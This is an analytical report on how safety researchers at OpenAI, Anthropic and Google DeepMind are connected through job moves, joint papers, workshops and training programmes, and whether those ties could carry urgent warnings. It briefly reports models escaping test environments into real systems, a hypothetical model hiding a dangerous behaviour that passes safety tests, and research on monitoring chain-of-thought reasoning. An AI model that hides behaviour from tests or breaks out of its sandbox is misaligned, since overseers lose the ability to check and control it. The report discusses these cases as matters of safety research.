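# Personal ties and staff moves among safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

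## What is a personal tie between labs, and what would it have to carry in an emergency?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, investors and staff. Each also employs safety researchers, who study how to keep AI models reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Some of these researchers have worked for two of the three companies, and others have written papers with people at a rival, so someone who discovers a danger at one lab may well have a friend at another. Whether that friendship helps in an emergency also depends on what the person has signed, what the company allows, what the law protects, and who at the other lab receives the warning.

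The three companies' safety work overlaps. Google DeepMind's main group is its AGI Safety and Alignment Team ("alignment" means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend). Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes the team's research on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The team also works on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and on tests that give a model a chance to commit sabotage. Anthropic has alignment and interpretability teams too, along with a Frontier Red Team that analyses what advanced models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, outlines its safety work from research to release, starting with sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments), then alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards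 against misuse. A safety researcher at one lab can therefore usually find someone at another who would understand a technical finding without much explanation.

Few people work on AI safety, even by the larger estimates. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of that column, gives the figure as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 staff at the three labs and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time technical workers in the whole field, and only 15 at OpenAI. Hiring is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the two counts probably differ in whom they include.

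### Kinds of personal tie

A personal tie is a relationship between two individuals at different labs that exists without any agreement between their employers. Former colleagues are the obvious example. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter he published with Wang and Balesni after OpenAI fired all three in the autumn of 2026. Liu (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, names two people who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. Joe Benton did alignment research at OpenAI and later led the Anthropic team that studies how people could supervise AI cleverer than themselves. Jacob Coxon worked at both companies on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Benton and Coxon had both left Anthropic by mid-September 2026, so a friend at OpenAI who relied on either as a contact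 there would have needed to find another.

Co-authorship is a second source of ties. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni started a position paper on why developers should keep the chain of thought readable. It drew in people from across the industry, and its co-authors included Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind. Writing a paper with someone is a fair way to learn whether they are careful, which matters if they later call with bad news. Looser friendships come from research programmes, workshops and mentoring. Google DeepMind's team alone advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, and a junior researcher it advises one year may work at another lab the next.

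Contacts set up by the companies differ from personal ties because they would survive any one employee's departure. For example, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with its two rivals for several weeks, according to its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. But official work can also create personal ties, which do not lapse when the job ends. Balesni's job at OpenAI included cross-company work on commitments to keep models monitorable. He understood senior people there to support this work, and it gave him a reason to talk to people at other companies.

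### The Friday evening example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at lab A finds on a Friday evening that a common training method has given a model a dangerous hidden behaviour. The model passes the usual safety tests but misbehaves in situations they do not cover. A former teammate now works at lab B, which is probably using the same method. If people at lab B knew by Saturday, they could stop their training run, or keep their model away from the lab's own systems while they looked for the same fault. If they first read about it in a paper the following spring, their model might already have been in use for months.

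Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a real training error that Anthropic missed across several models, which makes the case more plausible.

The researcher at lab A would be passing on an urgent warning: specific information about a danger that another lab could act on within hours or days. The researcher would need to name the method, describe the behaviour and explain how to test for it; "Be careful with your new model" would not be enough. Those are also the details that a company has most reason to keep to itself, so a vaguer hint would be safer for the researcher to give but harder for the other lab to use.

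Much of the safety information that passes between labs doesn't meet that standard. Gossip lacks the necessary detail. For example, Korbak and colleagues mention a leak to The Information, a technology news outlet, about "supposed new, less monitorable architectures", and deny being its source. A researcher at a rival lab who heard only that would have reason to worry but nothing specific to test. Published research has the detail but usually arrives too late for a danger of this sort, although it works better than a phone call for slow problems because everyone can read and check it. A regulator that receives a report may or may not tell lab B.

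Finally, a public statement goes to everybody. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 AI employees from rival companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon announced his departure with posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Both may be important warnings, but neither identified anything that an engineer at another lab could switch off that night.

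Fortune also reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within roughly a week of each other that models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. So two labs can run into much the same danger at nearly the same time, as the Friday example assumes. The announcement dates do not show when each company first knew, or whether either learned anything from the other beforehand.

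### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded non-profit through which member companies share information on AI threats and vulnerabilities, under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. In May 2026 it published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief comparing three activities that people tend to confuse. The first three rows below condense that comparison, and the last row adds the Friday call.

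| | When | Direction | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many ways | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set window | One way, usually from company to authority | Regulators, oversight bodies |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on context | Internal teams, affected parties |
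| Friday evening call | Within hours of the discovery | Mostly from lab A to lab B | Two individuals |

The call fits none of the forum's categories well. Like information sharing, it is voluntary and depends on trust, but a particular discovery prompts it, and it is as urgent as incident response. Lab B might count as an "affected party", but the forum's list of outsiders whom a company may bring into a response includes lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, and no rival developers.

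The Friday finding does count as a precursor under the brief, because nobody has yet come to harm. The forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits precursors and near-misses better than formal reporting does. It worries that broad reporting duties would make companies more guarded with one another. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the forum, whose members would have to do the reporting. The forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's slides of the same title (2026), from a workshop at the US standards agency.

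### The steps a warning must pass

For the Friday finding to help lab B, someone at lab A has to notice the danger, see that lab B may share it, know whom to tell and be free to tell them. The person at lab B then has to believe the warning and get it to somebody with the power to act. A failure at any of these six steps stops the warning. If, for illustration, each step had an independent four-in-five chance of going well, the warning would get through about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

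The chances are not really independent, and a personal tie improves some of them far more than others. It does not help anyone notice the fault. It helps a lot with seeing that lab B is exposed, because the researcher at lab A has some idea how a former teammate likes to train models. Lab B's current work is confidential, though, so the researcher will often be guessing.

Knowing whom to tell in an emergency can be hard because the organisation charts keep changing. TNW reported that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The following month the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic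 model risks* (2026), which names Saachi Jain as the head of safety by then. An outsider using a contact list from June would have rung the wrong person. A friend can still be reached after a reorganisation, but may work in a team that has nothing to do with the problem.

Having a friend at another lab does not give a researcher permission to share information with them. The forum's brief treats legal ambiguity about what people may share as an obstacle even between companies that want to share, and an individual can lose their job over it. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI fired, maintain that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while Korbak worked with outside investigators on a security incident. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends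 firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Each side has an interest in its own version, and neither version concerns an emergency call to a rival. But the two sides still disagree about whether the rules were clear, and someone at lab A deciding alone on a Friday night would find this even harder to judge.

Lab B also has to decide whether to believe the warning, which could be an honest alarm, a mistake, or a competitor's attempt to make it lose a week. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote to old colleagues that conversations after leaving had changed his view of OpenAI, and that his earlier attitude to its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been "far too cynical". EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reported the letter in December 2026. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that people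 inside a lab can think less of a rival than they would if they talked to its staff more. A former teammate starts with more trust than a stranger from the same company.

Convincing one researcher is still not enough, since few researchers can halt a training run on their own authority. The former teammate has to persuade a manager, and the personal trust that made the call convincing helps much less with a manager who has never met the caller. The forum similarly cautions that an organisation able to receive reports through official channels may lack the capacity to act on them.

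### Contracts and legal terms

Several kinds of rules affect whether the researcher at lab A may speak. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a person to reveal an employer's non-public information, which would include the Friday finding even if lab B needed it. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Someone who receives a trade secret can also face legal trouble. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. The allegations concern recruitment, but a cautious lawyer at lab B might consider them before the lab accepts a tip about lab A's training methods.

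A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company even when the criticism reveals no secret, so a former employee who signed one in an exit agreement with lab A could breach it just by calling the lab's model unsafe. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time, so in the example, a former teammate bound by one might not be at lab B yet.

Legal sign-off is approval by a company's lawyers or managers before an employee may share information outside. It would make the call safe for the caller, if someone with the authority to give it can be reached at the weekend. Whistleblower protection is law that shields a person from retaliation for reporting certain dangers or violations to certain recipients. A friend at a competing company is not clearly one of those recipients.

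### A thin public record

Private conversations between researchers leave few public traces. If the Friday call went well, lab B would quietly fix its model, and neither person would have much reason to mention the call, particularly if the caller had broken a contract to make it. The calls that become public are probably those that ended in a dismissal, a lawsuit or a leak. Korbak and colleagues described their outside contacts in such detail only because OpenAI had fired them.

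The lack of documented warnings between friends is therefore only weak evidence that such warnings do not happen, and no evidence that they do. Job changes are easier to trace because people tend to announce them.

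## How often do safety researchers move between the labs, and in which direction?

Since December 2023, at least six safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Two former Anthropic employees, Dylan Scandinaro and Tomek Korbak, have taken safety jobs at OpenAI. These figures include only publicised moves, so the true numbers are probably higher. Broader counts of technical staff also show more people moving from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way.

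### The history of moves to Anthropic

A group of former OpenAI employees, reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards, founded Anthropic in 2021 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Two of them were executives who had left OpenAI in 2020 (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). So Anthropic employed people with friends at OpenAI from the start. The founders' knowledge of OpenAI's methods is now far too old to help with a warning, but some of them presumably still have friends there.

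The next large movement followed the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much cleverer than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it began. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month. His new team was to study how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, and how to automate alignment research. Lazzaro thought the new role sounded almost identical to the old one. That similarity is useful for urgent warnings, because a former colleague with an alarming result could call Leike and skip most of the background.

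John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 but left within about six months for the start-up Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and later joined the same start-up, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Moves to Anthropic continued in 2026. In January, Andrea Vallone joined its alignment team after three years at OpenAI, where Vallone had founded the Model Policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. Vallone reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In July, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a senior safety and policy executive would leave OpenAI and that several former OpenAI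 staff had already gone to Anthropic.

Anthropic has also hired people who study AI's effects on society. The founding hires of its Anthropic Institute include Zoë Hitzig, previously at OpenAI, who works on economics, and Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, who works on the rule of law. Neither would be an obvious contact for questions about a faulty training method, though either might know the right person to ask.

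### Moves in other directions

Scandinaro worked on AI safety at Anthropic before becoming OpenAI's Head of Preparedness in February 2026. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned for the two of them to work on changes across the whole company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In principle, this gave Anthropic's researchers an excellent tie to OpenAI, since Altman listened to the head of Preparedness. But OpenAI had reportedly split the team up by August, and it fired Korbak in the autumn. Anthropic staff who wanted to reach a former teammate at OpenAI had worse options at the end of 2026 than in the spring.

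None of these examples involves a safety researcher joining Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because newspapers are far more likely to report senior people leaving OpenAI than a research scientist joining a large team in London.

Other safety researchers have left the three labs altogether. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Someone who believes that has little reason to switch from one frontier lab to another. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at both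 OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

People also come back from government. Paul Christiano, who had worked at CAISI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. A board seat isn't a staff move, and Christiano will not be following training runs day to day, but a board member who gets a worrying call at a weekend can question senior managers, which most researchers cannot easily do then.

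### Counts of technical staff

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported them in August 2026. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It used public information compiled that month, so it may have missed some people. It counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", a job title that AI companies use loosely. It left out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and people in non-technical roles.

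Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the other 40% founded companies. Two of the best-known departures came within a day of each other in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI.

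Zeki also compared arrivals with departures at each company. The table sets its figures beside older retention data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm.

| | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
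| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |

A company can reach a ratio of 22 to 1 in the first column by keeping its staff or by hiring very fast, and Anthropic has done both. Google DeepMind's ratio is hard to compare with the others because it covers a later and shorter period, which includes a run of prominent exits. Its ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023.

The first two columns together give a rough estimate of how many people leave. Suppose OpenAI starts a year with 100 technical staff and grows by 97. If it hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, each departure corresponds to a net gain of 4.7, so about 21 people leave (97 ÷ 4.7). The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 7 (152 ÷ 21). These estimates assume that 2025 was a typical year for growth, and they would be lower as a share of average headcount, since both companies roughly doubled or more. SignalFire's retention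 figures suggest a similar rate for OpenAI, since a company that keeps 67% of its hires for two years loses about 18% of them a year. For Anthropic, the figure is about 11%.

The most quoted figures on direction also come from SignalFire (2025), which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and put the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire took its employment data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date. It invests in AI companies and advertises its tracking platform to founders, so the report also serves as marketing. The report is now a year and a half old, so it is a better record of past moves than of those in late 2026.

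The labs' difference in size may explain part of the 11 to 1 ratio. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another, and all of them are equally likely to switch, five will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves to the larger. SignalFire attributed some of the imbalance to DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff, which suggests that it compared numbers of people, not each person's odds of moving. The ratio also means that some engineers left Anthropic for DeepMind.

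### How many of them are safety researchers?

Neither firm separated safety researchers from other technical staff, and the two groups may behave differently. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Pay presumably matters to safety researchers too, but Lazzaro argued that a company's safety record was starting to affect where people chose to work, and safety staff have more reason than most to care about it. In 2024 this favoured Anthropic, but Benton's exit suggests that by September 2026 it could also lead people to leave the company.

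Because Zeki excludes managers, its data may omit people like Leike, who runs a team. This matters because team leaders are best able to act on a warning.

Roughly ten safety researchers might move from OpenAI to Anthropic each year. Mentat's summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, so if one in five leaves each year, that makes 40 departures. The estimate assumes that a quarter of them go to Anthropic, the same proportion as for people leaving DeepMind. With the much stricter count of 15 technical safety workers at OpenAI, the estimate falls to fewer than one a year.

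The lower estimate is too low. Leike, Schulman, Vallone, Burns, Pavel Izmailov and Jan Hendrik Kirchner all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic after December 2023. That is at least two moves a year from publicised cases alone, so the true figure for this route is probably between two and ten. Moves by safety staff between Google DeepMind and either of the other labs are harder to estimate because fewer of them are publicised.

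### The twelve authors of one OpenAI paper

One group of colleagues shows how departures create ties between labs. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a weak model could usefully supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI cleverer than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. Leike later listed the same subject among the plans for the new team at Anthropic.

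The paper had twelve authors, all at OpenAI, and was a project of the Superalignment team. Ten were primary authors, so most of the twelve had probably worked together closely. At publication, all 66 pairs of coauthors (12 × 11 ÷ 2) were at the same company.

| Author | Later employer | Latest date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | January 2026 |
| Pavel Izmailov | Anthropic, alongside a post at New York University | February 2026 |
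| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Anthropic | August 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | SSI, Sutskever's own start-up | June 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Left Anthropic; current employer not established | April 2026 |
| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar, Jeff Wu | Not checked for this count | – |

Izmailov's personal web page lists both of the jobs the table gives for him, and Kirchner's job comes from the Foresight Institute profile *Jan Kirchner*. The four authors with a known employer form six pairs, three with both people now at Anthropic and three with one person at Anthropic and the other at SSI. No pair is confirmed as split between OpenAI and Anthropic, but this reflects gaps in the table more than anything about the labs.

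The number of pairs split between OpenAI and Anthropic depends on where the seven unchecked authors now work. If all seven are still at OpenAI, they form 21 pairs with the three people at Anthropic. If two followed Leike to Anthropic and five stayed, there are 25 pairs (5 × 5), the most possible with Burns left out. If all seven left for other companies, there are none. Checking their public profiles would take an afternoon and would need repeating every few months.

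If *n* members of a twelve-person team move to another lab, *n*(12 − *n*) pairs of former teammates are split between the two labs. One departure creates 11 such ties and six create 36. After that the number falls, reaching zero if all twelve move. Colleagues who leave together keep their friendships, but both friends now work at the new lab. A steady one-way flow can therefore weaken the connection between two labs as it empties the teams it draws on.

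The AlphaFold group is a useful comparison because Zeki tracked its authors. Of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind and 16 remain. Jumper and two colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, are at Anthropic, so there are at least 48 pairs of co-authors split between the two labs (3 × 16). AlphaFold researchers are not safety researchers, but DeepMind has reassigned most of the paper's authors, some of them to work related to Gemini, and a former AlphaFold colleague there might well know who could check a training run.

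Counting pairs overstates how many separate routes a warning has. The 21 possible pairs would involve only ten people, and the three at Anthropic would probably all take a warning to the same few managers. Some co-authors also lose touch or never got on, but one pair still on good terms is enough to pass on a warning.

### What a move adds and removes

Each time a researcher moves, the two labs gain a tie, but the old lab loses an insider. In the Friday evening example, the researcher at lab A has to guess whether lab B uses the same training method, and a former teammate now at lab B is the natural person to ask. If nobody had left and lab B had made the discovery instead, that teammate would be the right person at lab A to call, because they would know lab A's current work and have standing among its managers.

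Researchers' knowledge of their old lab also starts to go out of date as soon as they leave. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and would have to guess how it trains models now. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, so their knowledge is out of date before they start their new jobs.

Knowledge of who is in charge goes out of date almost as quickly. Heidecke had succeeded Weng as OpenAI's head of safety systems only in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the July 2026 reorganisation was the second in under two years to put OpenAI's safety staff under a research leader. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis said in August 2026 that he would hand day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

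Researchers who move keep their personal knowledge of former colleagues. Leike presumably still knows which former colleagues at OpenAI are careful and which exaggerate, and they know the same about Leike. When someone calls with an urgent warning, this may matter more than technical knowledge, because the caller can explain the method but can't give a stranger a reason to believe them.

A tie between labs also lasts only if both people stay where they are. If SignalFire's two-year retention rates applied to everyone, a friendship between someone at OpenAI and someone at Anthropic would have about a 54% chance of still connecting the two labs after two years (0.67 × 0.80). That estimate is pessimistic for long-serving staff, who may be more settled than new hires. Still, the labs need a continuing supply of new moves to stay connected, and much of a contact list made in 2024 is probably out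 of date.

### Which lab would hear first?

A one-way flow of staff doesn't by itself produce a one-way flow of warnings, because friends can contact each other whichever way one of them moved. Vallone and a former teammate at OpenAI, for example, could each call the other. Google DeepMind, which loses many people to its rivals, has plenty of employees with a friend at Anthropic.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and lead its safety work, so a warning from an OpenAI researcher could reach someone with authority there in one or two conversations. A warning from Anthropic to OpenAI would more often reach a former teammate who stayed at OpenAI and may have no say over training. Anthropic would therefore probably be the first of the three labs to hear of a danger discovered at one of its rivals.

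When Anthropic's staff find a dangerous fault, they are better placed to judge whether a rival has the same problem. Many of them have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the most recent arrivals will have a fair idea of how those companies train their models. Few people at OpenAI or DeepMind have worked at Anthropic, because so few leave it for a rival. An OpenAI researcher who finds such a fault may have a good friend to call at Anthropic but no idea whether Anthropic has the same problem.

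Google DeepMind looks the most likely to hear news late. Its ties are mainly with people who chose to leave, so it depends on them to call their former colleagues. Some would readily do so for a former teammate, but the lab's leadership has changed since they left, and they would first have to ask who now works on what.

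## What connects safety researchers who work at different labs?

Many safety researchers know people at rival labs without having worked for the same company. They have written papers together, gone to the same workshops, supervised the same trainees or worked a few desks apart in a shared building. In 2026 hundreds of staff at rival labs also signed the same open letters. These connections reach more people than job changes do, but most are weaker, and they nearly always involve information that is public or soon will be.

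### Joint papers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of researchers at rival labs writing together. It argues that a model's written reasoning gives developers a chance to catch the model planning to misbehave, and that some training methods could destroy that chance. It recommends that developers measure how readable the reasoning stays, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. Of the 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The other 13 came from universities, non-profits and other companies, including Meta and Amazon.

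The 22 authors from the three labs form 151 pairs who worked for different labs at the time (11 × 6 + 11 × 5 + 6 × 5). Some of those pairs may never have exchanged a message, and somebody in the middle of the list may only have commented on a draft. The strongest ties are probably among the two lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, and the three senior authors: Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic.

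When the paper came out, both lead authors worked outside the frontier labs, Korbak at the UK institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Rivals may find it easier to sign a paper coordinated by an outsider. OpenAI later hired and then fired both men, who had coordinated the whole group.

The paper makes it easier for researchers at different labs to warn each other about training and design choices that could make a model's reasoning unreliable as evidence. It lists several, such as rewarding reasoning for looking good or adopting designs that let a model reason without words. If an Anthropic researcher had noticed the training error that Redwood Research later described, a co-author at OpenAI would have needed only one sentence to understand what had gone wrong and why it mattered.

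Co-authors usually have repeated contact as they pass drafts around and argue about wording, but they don't have to share secrets. The position paper drew on published research, and its authors wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which analysed 80 papers from the same three labs, noted that its method missed unpublished work and that sharing results with competitors might hurt a company commercially. Co-authors at rival labs therefore mostly see the part of each other's work that both companies are happy to release, which at first would not include the Friday evening finding.

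The researchers still have reasons to discuss the subject. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that explicit training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. It also warned that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on the whole method of monitoring it.

A broader group met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included Matthew Jagielski and Gabriel Nicholas of Anthropic, Katherine Lee of OpenAI, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who had also worked on the chain-of-thought paper. Those four make only five pairs from different labs. The document supports sharing safety research between competitors, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".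 A hidden fault in a lab's training method would probably fall under that exception.

### What co-authorship networks show

*What Holds AI Safety Together*, a study by a group of social science PhD students, maps co-authorship among the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students report that more than 95% of these people belong to a single network, connected through chains of co-authors. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions. But they ranked well below the leading universities on a measure of how closely an institution is tied to other well-connected ones, and the students call the labs "surprisingly insular".

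Fewer than 10% of the authors had listed different employers on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the quarter of authors who most often sit on the shortest route between two others. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career, as Korbak did when he went from Anthropic to the UK institute and then to OpenAI. Job changes and joint papers therefore overlap as sources of ties, because the same people account for a lot of both.

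The students weighted each pair of co-authors by 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors on the paper. A pair on a two-author paper gets a weight of 1, while a pair on a 41-author paper gets about 0.16, so it would take more than six papers of that size to match one two-author paper. This seems a fair guide to how well co-authors know each other.

On their map of institutions, by contrast, a paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another gets a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). The chain-of-thought paper would give OpenAI and Google DeepMind a weight of 4.2 (ln 67), compared with 0.7 for a paper with one author from each. A position paper with many authors can therefore make two labs look close without making most of their individual researchers look much closer.

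The 200 papers are a small sample that the students chose by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. One commenter estimated that adding the papers listed by training fellowships and similar groups would bring the total to 400 to 500. Lab researchers mentor many fellowship projects, so a larger sample might make the labs look less insular.

### Workshops and conferences

The main series of events that technical researchers attend by invitation is the Alignment Workshop, run by the non-profit FAR.AI. According to its *Past Events* page, researchers from leading labs and universities organised the first one in San Francisco in February 2023, and 80 people came. More than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* that December, just before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Shah and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind spoke at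 the *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026, and their colleague Victoria Krakovna sat on its programme committee. Noam Brown of OpenAI spoke at the Seoul workshop that July.

These events are off the record by default. According to the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* page, the rule covers every interaction at the venue and every message on the event's platforms, unless a participant clearly agrees to reporting. Organisers can remove people who break it and bar them from later events. Journalists attend, and most of the detailed guidelines concern them. The rule should keep unguarded remarks out of the newspapers, but it doesn't change what a speaker's NDA with their employer allows. It also leaves some doubt about whether listeners may tell their managers about a worrying remark, which they would need to do if it were an urgent warning.

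The Chatham House Rule would suit a warning better. It lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it or where that person works. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes an invitation-only meeting held under this rule at a resort outside Washington in February 2026. A guest could tell their own lab that a common training method had produced a hidden fault, without naming the company that found it, and the lab could test its model. A manager might take an anonymous tip less seriously, though. The previous year's guests included the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark but also former members of Congress and law professors, so the meeting is probably a better place to discuss policy than training runs.

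The *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* was free and open to people of any background, with up to 300 attending in person and no limit online. Krakovna was listed as a speaker there too. Speakers couldn't discuss confidential findings on stage at such an open event, but people who met there could keep in touch.

None of these gatherings happens often enough for researchers to rely on it to deliver an urgent warning in person. The San Diego and London workshops were about three months apart, and the London and Seoul workshops about four. Someone who found a danger at a random moment in that period would have waited about eight weeks, on average, for the next workshop. But workshops can give people someone to call in the meantime.

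### Training programmes, shared offices and forums

Training programmes bring the same people together every week. The best known is MATS, which took 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer of 2026, mostly in Berkeley with a smaller group in London. One group of mentors shares applicants and often supervises projects jointly. That group's season opens with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects to the fellows. When an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher supervise the same project, they have reason to talk regularly for months and they see how the other reacts to a surprising result, which helps if one later needs to warn the other.

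The fellows also become contacts. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. People who spent a summer in the same programme can end up at competing labs a year later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has supervised about 60 fellows, so he is well placed to know who works where. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year, so these ties should multiply faster from now on. But most of the fellows' work is meant for publication, which gives mentors good reason to choose problems that are safe to discuss with outsiders.

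Shared offices allow more casual contact. Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley that gives selected people and organisations long-term access, offers visiting fellowships of three to six months, and hosts weekly seminars. Constellation's *Head of Communications*, a job advert from 2025, put the number of people using the building at more than 100 a week. A newer advert, *Expression of Interest*, puts it at more than 200, from dozens of organisations in industry, government, universities and the non-profit sector. Recruitment adverts tend to exaggerate, but the increase is plausible given how fast the field has grown.

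A researcher in a shared office building can discuss a discovery in person with someone from another organisation the day it happens, though visitors' NDAs still apply to informal conversations. The MATS office in London is a smaller shared space, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* mentions that one cohort visited Google DeepMind's London offices.

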